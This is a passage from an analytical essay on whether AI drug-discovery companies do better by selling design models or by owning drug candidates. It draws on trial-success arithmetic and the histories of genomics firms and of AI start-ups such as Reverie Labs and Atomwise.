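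*AI in Drug Discovery*, an essay by K.Z. Szalay of the AI company Turbine, uses Paul and colleagues' work to argue that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. Their rates roughly support this, if that means the cost per approved drug. At those rates, each approval takes 24 discovery programmes, and cutting every failure rate by a fifth reduces that to 11. Szalay adds that in the earliest phases, saving money by running fewer experiments matters more than reducing failures. That is encouraging for companies selling AI models, because the models now on sale mostly work on those phases.

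An AI company could also try to help by testing far more molecules. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used a mathematical model to compare the value of more tests with that of better ones. They measured a test's quality, or predictive validity, by the correlation between how it ranks drug candidates and how they would rank in patients, where 1 is a perfect guide and 0 is useless. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1, say from 0.4 to 0.5, improved the choice of drugs more than testing ten times as many candidates.

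In one of their simulations, a tenth of the candidates were good enough to succeed. Finding each good one required screening 14 candidates with a single test that had a correlation of 0.9, or 70 with three tests in a row that each had a correlation of 0.6. The three tests also let through a higher share of bad candidates. Testing more candidates helped a lot when the test was already good. The correlations are assumptions, though, and researchers rarely know the real ones because they don't give patients the drugs that fail in the laboratory.

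This affects what a software company can charge. If a model only halves the design cost, no customer should pay more than $7 million per candidate for it. If it raises the Phase 2 success rate by ten points, it is worth more than twice as much, and the $3 million fee in the example would be a bargain. But the customer would need to believe in the improvement before paying for it.

A supplier may also struggle to keep the benefit of better predictions about disease. The OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* points out that once a trial publicly confirms that a mechanism works in patients, rivals can pursue it without having paid for the laboratory model that identified it. Strong patents protect a new molecule, so investors have more reason to fund chemistry than better ways of choosing what to make. The essay describes this as a distortion, but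 a company that expects it to continue has a reason to own molecules.

### How many trials it takes to prove a platform

A company with its own pipeline has another reason to run trials, because success in patients could prove that its whole platform works. However, it is hard to tell whether the success came from a good platform or from luck.

Suppose that an average company's drugs have a 30% chance of passing Phase 2, and that each trial's result is independent of the others. The binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k successes in n trials:

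P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the chance that one trial succeeds, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. The chance that all ten of ten trials fail is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so an average company that can afford ten Phase 2 trials will almost always have at least one success.

For exactly six successes, the formula gives 210 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴, or 3.7%. Seven or more successes add another 1.1%, so an average company has a 4.7% chance of at least six. Statisticians usually call a result significant if luck alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Six successes just meet that standard, but five don't, because an average company gets five or more 15% of the time.

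A company could have a much better platform and still miss this target. If its true success rate were 50%, it would have only a 38% chance of six or more successes in ten trials. At a true rate of 40%, the chance would be 17%. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a company would need about 35 trials if its true rate were 50% and nearly 140 if it were 40%. One company would thus find it practically impossible to demonstrate the improvement that made owning drugs the best choice in the earlier table.

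Even six successes could mislead investors. If 20 average companies each ran ten trials, there would be a 62% chance that at least one reached six by luck. Liu notes that investors may also discount good results from improved drugs against proven targets, since others have already shown that blocking those targets works. If such drugs passed Phase 2 half the time, a company would need nine successes in ten trials rather than six.

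The trials are also expensive. At the success rates in the example, a company needs 27 preclinical candidates to get ten drugs into Phase 2. Designing them and testing each as far as it gets would cost about $1 billion. Liu warns that a company starting from discovery may run out of time or money first. Liu recommends assuming average success rates and trying to run trials more cheaply, because a company can measure its costs long before it knows its success rate. This is also Formation Bio's strategy, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

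A company that only sells models could in principle learn from many customers' trials without paying for any of them. But the customers would have to share their results, and the company would still have to separate the model's contribution from that of the customers' scientists. Laboratory tests can show in weeks, without any trials, that a model finds molecules that bind. That evidence might be enough to sell a design tool, but it is little help in predicting whether the drugs will work.

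### Whether abundant candidates would hurt owners

Owning drugs pays only if drug candidates remain valuable, and AI may make them less valuable by making them common. Liu argues that the number of candidates has roughly doubled over the past decade while US approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. A typical attractive target used to have two or three drugs in development and now has seven or eight. If better models let many more companies design a plausible drug for the same target, each drug should be worth less.

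Suppose that, in the example, extra competitors halve the value of a drug that has passed Phase 2, from $1 billion to $500 million. The value of a newly chosen candidate then falls by almost 90%, from $27 million to $3 million, because the trials ahead cost as much as before. Cheaper design would offset part of this loss for companies that make their own candidates, but they could save at most $13.5 million per candidate.

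The deal data for 2025 don't show that prices are already falling in this way, which should affect the earliest drugs most. BioSpace reports that large drug companies paid less upfront for Phase 1 and Phase 2 drugs than in 2024, but more for preclinical ones. Goodwin found that the median value of early-stage deals rose slightly and that a larger share of it came upfront. One year of data can't rule out a longer decline, and buyers may have picked better candidates.

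Investors have been more cautious than buyers. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) found that licensing remained strong in the first half of 2026, with capital still concentrated on later-stage drugs. The median venture round for a company with a Phase 1 drug fell from $56 million in 2024 to $38 million in 2025, according to J.P. Morgan, while the median for Phase 2 companies rose from $50 million to $60 million. Preclinical companies also raised less. Fierce Biotech's *Early-stage funding slumps toward post-pandemic low, piling more pressure on biotech startups* (2026) puts first-time biotech funding at $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier. An excess of candidates could explain the weaker early-stage funding, but so could a general shortage of venture money or large companies' need to replace drugs about to lose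 their patents.

The case for abundance is therefore plausible but unproven. It is strongest for popular targets. For example, more than 100 programmes in 2025 were aimed at GLP-1, the target of the leading obesity drugs. Abundance is much less of a threat to a company with the only good molecule against a difficult target.

If drug candidates do become plentiful, pure model companies will be hurt too. The candidates would be plentiful because many companies had access to good design models, and that would push down the price of access. No customer would pay a $3 million fee for help with a candidate worth $3 million. Partners would also offer smaller upfront payments for molecules they could easily get elsewhere.

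The gains would go to companies that buy cheap candidates and run good trials, as long as the number of drugs passing Phase 2 stayed limited. Formation Bio is one such company. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Formation Bio Inc.'* lists a December 2025 deal in which Formation agreed to pay up to $605 million for most of the world rights to a drug ready for Phase 1. An AI company that moved from selling models to owning preclinical candidates would still be selling something that many others could make, so the move would do little to protect it from an abundance of candidates. For that protection, it would have to take its drugs through Phase 2, where most of the money and risk are.

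## What happened to earlier discovery technologies

Drug companies have bought discovery technology from specialist firms before. In the 1990s, start-ups sold them databases of human genes, collections of ready-made chemicals and software for designing molecules. Most of the best-known sellers later turned to making drugs, with very mixed results. By contrast, Illumina, the leading supplier of DNA sequencing technology, brings in billions of dollars a year and has never developed a drug.

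Gary Pisano, a Harvard business professor and author of *Science Business* (2006), described three generations of biotech companies in an interview with *strategy+business*. The first, which included Genentech, set out to make and sell their own drugs. From the mid-1980s, a second generation did early research and left development to larger partners. A third sold access to research platforms after the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. By 2001 that approach was faltering, and companies were returning to making drugs.

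### Selling genes against a free rival

Genes carry instructions for making proteins, and most drugs act on proteins, so a database of newly discovered genes looked like a list of new drug targets. Incyte, founded in 1991, had retreated from drug development by the end of 1994 to sell such a database, according to In Vivo's *Incyte Serves up Information*. Any drug company could subscribe. BioWorld reported that Pfizer agreed to pay $25 million over three years, about $9 million of it for Incyte shares. The first six subscribers together committed more than $100 million.

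By the end of 2002, Incyte had more than 100 customers, and none had supplied as much as a tenth of its revenue in either of the previous two years. According to theories of specialist suppliers, this is the right kind of customer base, but the business still failed. The percentages in Incyte's *Form 10-K* (2003) imply that revenue from database and related licensing agreements fell from about $173 million in 2001 to $98 million in 2002. The company's total revenue in 2003 was only $47 million.

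The main reason was that customers had a free alternative. The Human Genome Project published its results within 24 hours of obtaining them, according to the Sanger Centre's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000). Customers were also cutting their research budgets. Incyte's chief business officer told BioWorld that the company would have had to invest substantially just to keep revenue steady. In February 2004, Incyte announced that it would close its California database operation and cut 257 jobs.

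Celera competed even more directly with the public project. The geneticist Craig Venter launched the company in 1998 to sequence the genome faster and sell the results. *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information* (Pollack, 2005) reported that about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions subscribed at its peak, and that a big drug company might pay millions of dollars a year. Celera's revenue peaked at $121 million in the year to June 2002 and was heading for about $30 million three years later. The public project's free data ruined Celera's subscription business, and Celera had helped to bring that data forward. Its challenge had prompted the public project to seek more money and give priority to a rough draft, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

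Both companies turned to developing drugs in 2001, and only Incyte succeeded. It hired Paul Friedman, who had run research at a large drug company, and other experienced managers. Incyte (2026) reported revenue of $5.14 billion for 2025, including $3.09 billion from Jakafi, which treats certain blood cancers. Regulators first approved Jakafi in 2011, ten years after Incyte changed direction. The new team's chemistry seems to have contributed more to this success than the gene database, which probably helped mainly by making it easier for Incyte to raise money.

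Celera bought Axys, a drug discovery company, for about $173 million in shares. By 2005 it had two compounds in human trials, but a spokesperson told BioWorld that the work was "very expensive". In 2006 Celera sold several programmes to Pharmacyclics, a small company, for about $2 million in cash and $4.5 million in shares, plus possible milestone payments and royalties.

One of these programmes included a compound that blocks a protein called BTK. Celera thought blocking BTK could endanger the immune system, but Richard Miller, the cancer specialist who ran Pharmacyclics, knew that BTK is overactive in some blood cancers. Bend Bulletin's *Pharmacyclics’ ‘miracle cure’ is a story of persistence* (2016) describes how the company nearly ran out of money before the compound became the drug Imbruvica. AbbVie bought Pharmacyclics for $21 billion in 2015.

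Celera had owned an extremely valuable drug candidate without recognising its value. The royalty it kept was worth far more than the upfront payment. Quest Diagnostics, which bought Celera in 2011, sold the rights to that royalty in 2013 for $485 million.

### Selling targets to partners

Millennium, founded in 1993, searched for genes involved in disease and sold the resulting drug targets through discovery partnerships. Malone writes in *On biotech platform strategy* that it needed only $8.35 million of venture capital before it went public. In 1998 Bayer agreed to pay up to $465 million for 225 targets. Welch reported in BioWorld that Millennium would find and check the targets, while Bayer would screen chemicals against them and market any drugs.

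Millennium found targets quickly, identifying more than 140 for Bayer by September 2001, but turning them into drugs was harder. In Vivo's *Millennium Makes Its Case as a Drug Developer* reported that sceptics pointed out the company had delivered hundreds of targets to its partners without producing a clinical candidate.

By then Millennium was becoming a drug company. A deal with Aventis in 2000, worth up to $450 million, gave it a role in developing and marketing drugs for inflammation. It also bought companies that already had drugs. In the first quarter of 2003, Millennium earned $50.9 million from promoting a drug with a partner and $30.8 million from its research alliances. Takeda bought Millennium for $8.8 billion in 2008, mainly for Velcade, a blood cancer drug that Millennium had obtained by buying another company in 1999.

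Malone calculates that Millennium's share price had risen about a hundredfold since its first financing. That is an excellent result for early investors, but weak evidence that the company's discovery technology produced better drugs. The partnerships helped Millennium raise money and made its shares valuable, and it used those shares to buy drugs that others had discovered.

Human Genome Sciences came closer to following the hoped-for path from discovery tool to drug. In 1993 the drug company SmithKline Beecham agreed to pay it $125 million for first rights to its gene data. According to HBW Insight's *The Evolution of Genomics Dealmaking*, the price looked far too high until rival deals became more expensive. SmithKline later recovered some of the cost by selling other drug companies access to the data.

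Human Genome Sciences used its gene research to develop Benlysta, an antibody for the immune disease lupus. It shared the later costs and profits equally with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), the successor to SmithKline, which had been the first large customer for its data. The drug won approval in 2011, 18 years after the original deal, but slow early sales left the company open to a takeover. GSK bought the company for about $3.6 billion and gained full ownership of Benlysta (GSK, 2012).

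An AI company might find it harder to keep such a drug for itself. Compound's *Discovery Bio Platforms*, an investor's guide, explains that drug companies in the 1990s often accepted contracts that let them use data only for small-molecule drugs, because they made nothing else. The seller could keep the rights to antibodies and other proteins. Large drug companies now make all these kinds of medicine and would demand the right to use the data for any of them.

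AI companies have one advantage over the target sellers. Pisano argues that knowledge about biology is hard to sell because much of it rests on researchers' unwritten experience. Bayer still had to work out what to do with each target, whereas a partner can make and test an AI-designed molecule from its structure alone and needs to know much less about how the seller found it.

### Chemical libraries and design software

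Combinatorial chemistry was meant to speed up the next step, finding a molecule that acts on the target. Chemists combined chemical building blocks in many ways to make thousands or even millions of compounds for testing. Pharmacopeia and ArQule, both founded in 1993, sold these collections and related services to drug companies. But customers could buy similar equipment and learn the methods, and a larger collection did not necessarily contain better starting points for a drug.

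ArQule, whose largest customer was Pfizer, bought a cancer drug company, Cyclis, in 2003 and gave up chemistry services over the next few years. Its leading cancer drug then failed in late-stage trials. Merck agreed in 2019 to buy ArQule for $2.7 billion, mainly to obtain a different drug, a BTK inhibitor. By then, ArQule's investors had waited more than 15 years since the Cyclis purchase.

Pharmacopeia allows a more direct comparison because it owned both kinds of business. It merged with the design software company Molecular Simulations in 1998, then split in 2004. The drug discovery half kept the Pharmacopeia name and built a pipeline, but Ligand bought it in 2008 for about $70 million. The software half, Accelrys, expanded into laboratory data systems and sold to chemical and materials companies as well as drug makers. Dassault Systèmes bought it in 2014 for about $750 million, more than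 ten times as much. The comparison is imperfect, since Ligand bought Pharmacopeia during a financial crisis and Accelrys had merged with another software company, but the software business was the better one to own.

Software companies could also do badly. Tripos, which began selling molecular design software in 1979, never became a serious drug developer. Its costliest mistake was expanding into making compounds for drug companies, where it came to depend heavily on Pfizer. When that work ran out in the mid-2000s, Tripos broke itself up, and a private equity firm bought the software business in 2007 for about $26 million. That business later became part of Certara, which sells simulations of how drugs behave in the body and went public in 2020.

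### Why sequencing was a better business

Illumina sells machines that read DNA, along with the chemicals and other materials that each experiment uses up, known as consumables. *On AI Infrastructure in Biology*, by the investor Elliot Hershberg in The Century of Biology, gives Illumina's 2024 revenue as $4.4 billion. Consumables brought in 72% of that, or about $3.2 billion, and machines only 12%. In its core business, the company kept about 67 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct costs of its products.

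These repeat purchases are the clearest difference from Incyte and Celera. Once someone has published a gene's sequence, nobody needs to pay for it again, but a laboratory has to buy more chemicals for every new tumour sample it sequences. Lower prices also led scientists to find new uses for sequencing, so the market kept growing.

Patents on Illumina's sequencing chemistry kept rivals from copying it. Laboratories also had reason to stay with Illumina because other companies designed their tests and software for its machines. Its customers included universities, government institutes and companies that sell prenatal and cancer tests, so it did not depend on drug companies' research budgets.

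Even Illumina's sequencing business did not capture most of the value built on it. When Hershberg wrote, apparently in late 2025, Natera, a testing company that depended on sequencing, had a stock market value of about $31 billion, compared with about $18 billion for Illumina. Illumina had tried to move closer to patients by buying the cancer test company Grail in 2021, but competition authorities opposed the deal, and Illumina divested Grail in 2024.

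### The case for computing as a research supply

Hershberg argues that computing could become a routine purchase for biologists, as sequencing chemicals did. A scientist would pay to run a model that predicts a property of a protein, instead of making the protein and measuring that property in the laboratory. Hershberg has an interest in this outcome because Hershberg's employer, the venture firm Amplify Partners, has backed Boltz, which sells AI design models.

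Biologists have adopted AI quickly. The database of protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gained more than two million users in just over four years. Hershberg estimates that this is close to the number of biologists in the world. The drug company Amgen now predicts how thick a protein solution will be before making the protein, and drops proteins whose solutions are predicted to be too thick. If each prediction costs little money, scientists may run far more predictions than they ever ran experiments.

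Predictions could also replace some of the work that drug companies pay contract research organisations to do. Hershberg estimates that drug companies spend about $30 billion a year on these organisations. A more ambitious model might guide decisions that no existing experiment can settle, such as whether a drug will harm patients' livers. Hershberg compares such a product to the chip design software of Cadence Design Systems, which brings in more than $3 billion a year.

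These examples are better evidence that scientists will use AI than that they will pay a specialist for it. The AlphaFold database is free. Amgen uses its models in-house. Several large drug companies have invested in their own computing, which benefits chip makers such as Nvidia first. Hershberg recognises the problem and asks what would prevent a price war between suppliers, but leaves readers to estimate start-ups' share of the spending.

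Suppose biologists spent $10 billion a year on AI computing, roughly the size of the current sequencing market, and start-ups received a tenth of it. The start-ups would share $1 billion a year, less than a quarter of Illumina's revenue. That could support a few good companies, but probably not many with venture-sized valuations.

An AI design model has some of Illumina's protections, mostly in a weaker form.

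| Protection | Illumina | An AI design model |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Cover the sequencing chemistry | Protect a new molecule much better than the model |
| Repeat purchases | Every experiment uses up its chemicals | Every design needs computing, but users of an open model can buy that elsewhere |
| Switching costs | Other companies' tests and software work with its machines | Low if customers can send the same target to two models, higher if a model learns from their private data |
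| Buyers outside the drug industry | Universities, public institutes and medical testing companies | Some universities and industrial firms, but many can use free models |

Repeat purchases are the most promising of these. A company that runs a model on its own servers can charge for every design, and each new drug programme brings new work. But it can charge much more than its computing costs only as long as its model is clearly better than the free ones.

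A model company may still be in a stronger position than Celera was. Celera's product was a sequence of the human genome, which had little left to offer paying customers once the public project published its own. Drug design models can keep improving, so a seller with better data or methods could stay ahead of free versions for years. It would have to keep spending, as Incyte found when it looked at the cost of maintaining its revenue.

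### Choosing examples with hindsight

Seven failed or transformed companies and one great success can't establish a general rule, especially since people tend to remember the most dramatic stories. In *The emergence of commercial genomics*, Wiechers, Perin and Cook-Deegan (2013) tracked 470 genomics companies between 1990 and 2004, adding many to their list before anyone knew how they would turn out.

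Of the public companies, 55% worked on drugs or vaccines, about a quarter sold instruments for analysing DNA, and some did both. Five of the 15 most valuable companies in 2004 mainly sold instruments, laboratory supplies or medical tests. Selling tools was therefore common and sometimes successful. Owning drugs also didn't guarantee a profit, since most of the companies were still losing money.

Illumina was not among those 15. An investor looking for a successful toolmaker in 2004 would more likely have picked Affymetrix, which sold chips for measuring the activity of many genes at once. It too had patents, repeat purchases and many academic customers. But sequencing took over much of its market, and Thermo Fisher bought it in 2016 for about $1.3 billion. Those advantages seem to explain Illumina's success, but they did not protect Affymetrix from a better technology, and any company selling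 AI models today faces the same danger.

The stock market also influenced which companies became drug makers, and when. Wiechers and colleagues found that the total value of public genomics companies fell from $84 billion in 2000 to $40 billion in 2004. Before the fall, companies such as Millennium could use their highly valued shares to buy drug developers. Afterwards, investors had less patience with businesses that might never make a profit. In a calmer market, some companies might have kept selling technology for longer, but Incyte and Celera would still have faced a free competitor.

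The boom left some companies with enough money to start again. Incyte still had $294 million at the end of 2003, after losing $166.5 million that year. An AI company that wanted to do the same would need a similar reserve.

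## Histories of companies that moved from models to drugs

Like Millennium, many AI drug discovery companies that started in the 2010s began by working for drug companies and later announced that they were drug makers themselves. Their founders have blamed the change on small software budgets, partners who drop promising molecules, and investors who pay only for drugs. The fullest account comes from Reverie Labs, which tried all three ways of being paid within seven years.

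### Reverie Labs

Jonah Kallenbach and Ankit Gupta started Reverie in 2017, according to SynBioBeta's *A Virtual Drug Discovery Company*. Their models predicted how strongly a small molecule would bind to its target and how it would behave in the body. The company sold software and consulting to drug companies. BioPharmaTrend's *Reverie Labs*, an early directory entry, also lists custom models that Reverie built from its partners' data.

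In *How unfair is the coin?*, an essay from January 2025, Gupta explained what went wrong. The founders had assumed that an industry with such large research budgets would buy a lot of software. But each drug company split the authority to buy it, so large budgets did not lead to large sales. Gupta eventually counted tens of companies that might each pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and hundreds that might each pay tens of thousands. *Reverie Labs*, an entry in the anonymous archive Dead Startups, quotes the essay and gives Gupta's total as "more like double digit millions instead of billions".

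For example, if 50 large companies paid $500,000 a year each and 500 small ones paid $50,000 each, the suppliers' combined revenue would be $50 million a year. A start-up that won a fifth of that would have revenue of $10 million a year. A buyer would be unlikely to pay $1.4 billion for it, the price a venture fund needed in the example at the start.

Gupta's figure is too low as an estimate of the whole market for drug design software. Schrödinger alone earned about $60 million from software in 2018, and Cadence paid about $500 million in 2022 for OpenEye, a much older seller of molecular design software. The figure is more believable as an estimate of what a new company with unproven models could win from established suppliers. Reverie also gave its software business little time. It was already offering "molecules as a service" by March 2018, when it presented to investors at the end of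 the Y Combinator start-up programme.

This second business was a form of discovery partnership, and it was slow to sell. Reverie took 18 months to close its deal with Roche, which it announced in July 2020. So talks must have begun around the start of 2019, when the company had raised only about $7 million. The contract covered several drugs that block kinases, enzymes that switch many cell processes on and off and often malfunction in cancer. Reverie Labs (2020) announced an upfront payment of undisclosed size, possible milestone payments and a royalty that would vary with sales.

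Unlike software, molecules are expensive to supply. Each one cost about $2,000 to make, so testing 500 in a programme would cost $1 million in chemistry alone. Partners also tended to bring Reverie their harder targets, because a drug company has little reason to share royalties on a target its own chemists can handle. This reverses the lemons problem in drug licensing, because the customer keeps the best opportunities and the AI company gets the rest. Reverie's results would then make its models look worse than they were. In principle, a partner should pay more for help with a hard target, but Reverie was a young company that had spent 18 months on one sale and was in no position to insist.

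The partnerships did not help much with fundraising either. Gupta found that investors valued partnered programmes at close to zero. A partner could stop work because a competitor was ahead, the expected price of the drug had fallen or the trials would cost too much, and Reverie might never learn why. That valuation is too low, since later payments made up about half of the partnership's value in the earlier example. But an investor who can't see the partner's plans might reasonably ignore those payments.

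Reverie therefore put more effort into its own drugs. It raised $25 million in February 2021, bringing its total to more than $32 million, according to Goodwin's *Reverie Labs Raises $25 Million Series A Round* (2021). It hired experienced drug developers and paid outside laboratories to make and test its molecules. It specialised in kinase inhibitors that could enter the brain, which most kinase inhibitors cannot do.

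Reverie used its models in about ten programmes and consistently found potent and selective inhibitors within two months. Turning one into a molecule that was safe, lasted long enough in the body and reached the right tissue took months or years more. The models therefore shortened a step that was not the main source of delay. According to Dead Startups, in May 2023 the lead candidate was still in the laboratory and animal studies that come before human trials.

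Reverie also had far too little money for its new plan. At the stage costs in the earlier example, $32 million would take one candidate through design, animal tests and Phase 1 if nothing went wrong, with nothing left for a second candidate or Phase 2.

In February 2024 Ginkgo Bioworks (2024), which does biological research and engineering for other companies, announced that it had bought Reverie's software and computing infrastructure and hired four of its staff. Reverie had by then given up on selling software as a business. Ginkgo did not mention any drug candidates, and the price is not public. Dead Startups reports that the four employees received Ginkgo shares worth $3.53 million and infers that Reverie's investors lost most of their money, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

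### Judging a coin and judging the mint

The title of Gupta's essay comes from a comparison between drugs and unfair coins. A drug candidate has an unknown chance of working in patients, just as an unfair coin has an unknown chance of landing heads. The company that designs the candidate is the mint. When an AI company raises money for its platform, it asks investors to believe that its mint makes coins with better odds than other mints do.

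An investor can learn a lot about a single drug before it enters clinical trials. Chemists can measure how tightly the molecule binds, animal tests can reveal some kinds of harm, and an older drug may already have shown that blocking the same target helps patients. But an investor needs results from many drugs to judge the platform that produced them. Each result requires a clinical trial that takes years, and Reverie never ran one. Even ten Phase 2 trials usually wouldn't distinguish a platform with a 40% success rate from an average one with 30%.

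It makes sense for investors to value a company's drugs and largely ignore the platform that produces them. A single promising drug can therefore help a company raise money more than a much better model can, even though one drug is very weak evidence about the platform.

The comparison is less convincing for customers, who can judge a design tool from laboratory results alone. Reverie had decent evidence of that kind, having found potent inhibitors in about ten programmes. But customers could already find potent kinase inhibitors without it, and had more difficulty with the slow work that followed. The usual statistics for a model's accuracy also meant little to the chemists Reverie was trying to persuade. A model that saved them months of that later work might have sold better.

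### Seven companies compared

People often cite seven other companies as examples of the same change. Much of what follows comes from an October 2023 article about Atomwise in the trade magazine GEN and a late 2025 Endpoints News review of AI start-ups.

| Company | First product | Change of course | Stated reason | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomwise | AI screening of chemicals for partners | Announced in October 2023 | Only new or clearly better drugs let a company capture value | Now called Numerion Labs, and promoting its platform again |
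| Exscientia | Molecule design for drug companies | Gradual, and well under way by its 2021 stock market listing | To own a larger share of the drugs it designed | Part of Recursion, which bought it in 2024 |
| BenevolentAI | AI for finding drug targets, for itself and partners | No clear change | None | Off the stock market since 2025, after a failed trial and large job cuts |
| AbCellera | Antibody discovery for partners | 2023 | Investors give credit for molecules, not for technology | A drug developer, whose lead antibody was due to report trial results in 2026 |
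| Absci | Engineered bacteria that make proteins for drug companies | About 2023 | Partners pay more for drugs with early clinical data | Developing a hair loss drug after taking another antibody into Phase 1 |
| CHARM Therapeutics | An AI model for its own drug discovery | New leadership and a narrower focus in 2025 | To reach clinical proof of concept | Funded to start its first trial, planned for early 2026 |
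| AI Proteins | General protein design models for its own use | End of 2022 | Free models removed the return on building its own | Designing small protein drugs |

Of the seven companies, only Atomwise, Exscientia, AbCellera and Absci clearly moved from serving drug companies to owning drugs. The others had wanted to own drugs from the start. CHARM's founder, Laksh Aithani, hoped to build the next AstraZeneca. AI Proteins changed how it used AI but did not change what it planned to sell.

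In 2018, Drug Development & Delivery already listed BenevolentAI and Recursion among companies with AI-driven treatments in human trials, though BenevolentAI is often described as a technology company that turned to drugs. Recursion's founders set out to find new uses for existing drugs, and the company has always planned to develop medicines. Isomorphic Labs and Xaira, two of the richest newer companies, told Endpoints News that they were largely focused on building drug pipelines. Counting companies like these among those that switched from selling models to developing drugs exaggerates the size of that shift.

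None of the four companies that actually became drug makers had earned most of its revenue by selling access to a model. Atomwise ran its own AI and gave partners the resulting molecules. Exscientia designed molecules under contract, AbCellera found antibodies, and Absci began with a method for producing proteins. Their histories are therefore evidence about discovery partnerships and similar services. Reverie is the only company here that began by selling software, and it stopped within about a year. There is much less historical evidence against pure model companies than founders suggest.

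Iambic Therapeutics also moved into drugs and has done well so far. It started in 2019 as Entos, a platform developer, and changed its name in 2023 to mark the move, as BioCentury's *Iambic* (2025) describes. It raised $100 million in 2025 after its first clinical results. *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public* (Bell, 2026) reports a further $150 million from its stock market listing in October 2026. These sums show how much investors will pay for a company with drugs in trials, but not whether Iambic's investors would have earned less if it had kept to its platform.

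### Why Atomwise and AI Proteins changed course

Atomwise had found a way to serve many partners with little work for each. Its chief executive, Abraham Heifets, told GEN that this approach had suited a company whose strength was computing. Y Combinator's *Numerion Labs* credits Atomwise with more than 800 active programmes, though its partners included academic groups as well as drug companies. If high volume alone could make design services a good business, Atomwise should have been one of the companies where it did.

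The terms of Atomwise's best-known contract help explain why it wasn't. In 2022 Sanofi agreed to pay $20 million upfront for work on up to five targets, with possible later payments of more than $1 billion. The upfront payment was $4 million a target if all five were used. In the earlier example, owning the drug was more profitable on average even at $5 million. At Sanofi's price, owning drugs was worth the risk if Atomwise had enough money and its molecules were at least average.

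Heifets gave a different reason, arguing that only drugs that are the first or the best of their kind benefit patients or let a company profit. Atomwise chose a molecule that blocks TYK2, a protein involved in psoriasis and other immune diseases. This was a bold choice given that aim, because drugs against TYK2 were already on the market. Atomwise planned to seek permission to start human trials in the second half of 2024. In February 2025 it announced that it had appointed Steve Worland, an experienced drug developer, as chief executive to help expand its pipeline.

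Since then, the company seems to have moved partly back toward selling services. GleanMark's *NUMERION LABS Trademark* shows that Atomwise applied in October 2025 to register its new name for drug research on behalf of others and for AI as a service. Trademark lawyers list services broadly, so the application alone is weak evidence. But Y Combinator now describes the company as a pioneer of drug discovery platforms and does not mention it becoming a pharmaceutical company.

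In the last weeks of 2022, Chris Bahl, then chief scientist of AI Proteins, read papers describing RFdiffusion and Chroma, two AI models that could design new proteins. A university group led by David Baker had built RFdiffusion, and the drug company Generate:Biomedicines had built Chroma. Bahl concluded that such models would soon be available to everyone, so he stopped his team's work on general protein models. "I saw no path to ROI [return on investment] for generating a proprietary model," he told Endpoints News. His team turned to narrower uses of AI in drug development.

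Bahl was right about the models, both of which became freely available the following year. His decision also shows that a company that depends on fees for its model, unlike a drug maker, must compete with organizations that can give their models away. Generate could give Chroma away because it expected to earn its money from drugs, and a university has even less need to charge. Incyte and Celera faced a similar problem when the Human Genome Project published its data.

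But free protein models don't explain every company's move into making drugs. RFdiffusion and Chroma design proteins, while Atomwise searches for small molecules and AbCellera relied heavily on laboratory methods to find antibodies, so neither company lost its business to a free protein model in 2023.

### The funding downturn of 2022 and 2023

Atomwise, AbCellera and Entos all announced their changes in 2023, soon after investors had turned against early-stage biotech. The XBI, a fund that tracks shares in American biotech companies, lost more than 60% of its value between February 2021 and May 2022. *Boston Tech Week 2026* (2026), the law firm Fenwick's summary of a panel with a biotech chief executive and an a16z investor, describes how private companies found that they now needed a drug pipeline to raise their next round. Shareholders would fund drugs, but companies had to get money for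 their platforms from drug company partners.

CHARM raised money both before and after it moved from models to drugs. In 2022 it raised $50 million, largely because investors were excited about DragonFold, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. In 2025 it raised another $80 million based on laboratory and animal data and a plan to reach clinical proof of concept. By then, Aithani had left as chief executive by agreement with the board, and a veteran biotech entrepreneur was running the company.

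Cautious investors have good reason to prefer drugs already in trials, but not to prefer any drug over a profitable software business. Drugs take years to produce income, so they lose value when investors require a higher return, and the loss is proportionally much larger for drugs at an early stage. In the earlier example, raising the required return from 13% to 20% a year wiped out the owner's expected profit. The same increase cuts the value of a newly chosen candidate by more than half, from $27 million to $12 million, but cuts the value of a drug that has passed Phase 1 by less than a fifth, from $187 million to $153 million.

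However, few AI companies had a profitable software business to offer. They could ask investors to fund a platform with little revenue or a drug that might soon be in trials, and the drug was easier to value. Elliot Hershberg of Amplify Partners told Endpoints News that investors' preferences regularly swing between platforms and drugs. He said companies caught between tools and drugs were in a "weird danger zone". The article's examples included EvolutionaryScale, which joined a nonprofit in 2025 after raising $142 million.

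The downturn seems to have made companies commit to a change that many had already started. Reverie was offering molecules instead of software in 2018 and had its own drug programmes by 2020, when biotech funding was plentiful. Exscientia was also acquiring larger shares in its drugs before the downturn. Even Atomwise had begun work on its pipeline some years before it announced that it had become a pharmaceutical company.

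Venture funding has since recovered, but unevenly. Orrick (2026) reports that the number of American life science venture deals has fallen every year since 2021, while the total invested has risen every year since 2023. Much of the increase has gone to companies whose drugs are close to being shown to work in patients. Wu (2026) found in *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* that the first half of 2026 was the best for biotech venture funding since the start of 2022, although small start-ups were missing out.

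Some of the new money has gone to companies that sell models. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) lists $110 million for Boltz. If more of these companies can raise large rounds without moving into drugs, the shift to drugs in 2023 was partly due to timing. For now, investors remain demanding. In BioSpace's *AI Drug Discovery Platforms Face New Investor Bar*, one investor said that platforms that neither produce assets nor tie into a pipeline are "not going anywhere".

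### Lost control and the need for proof

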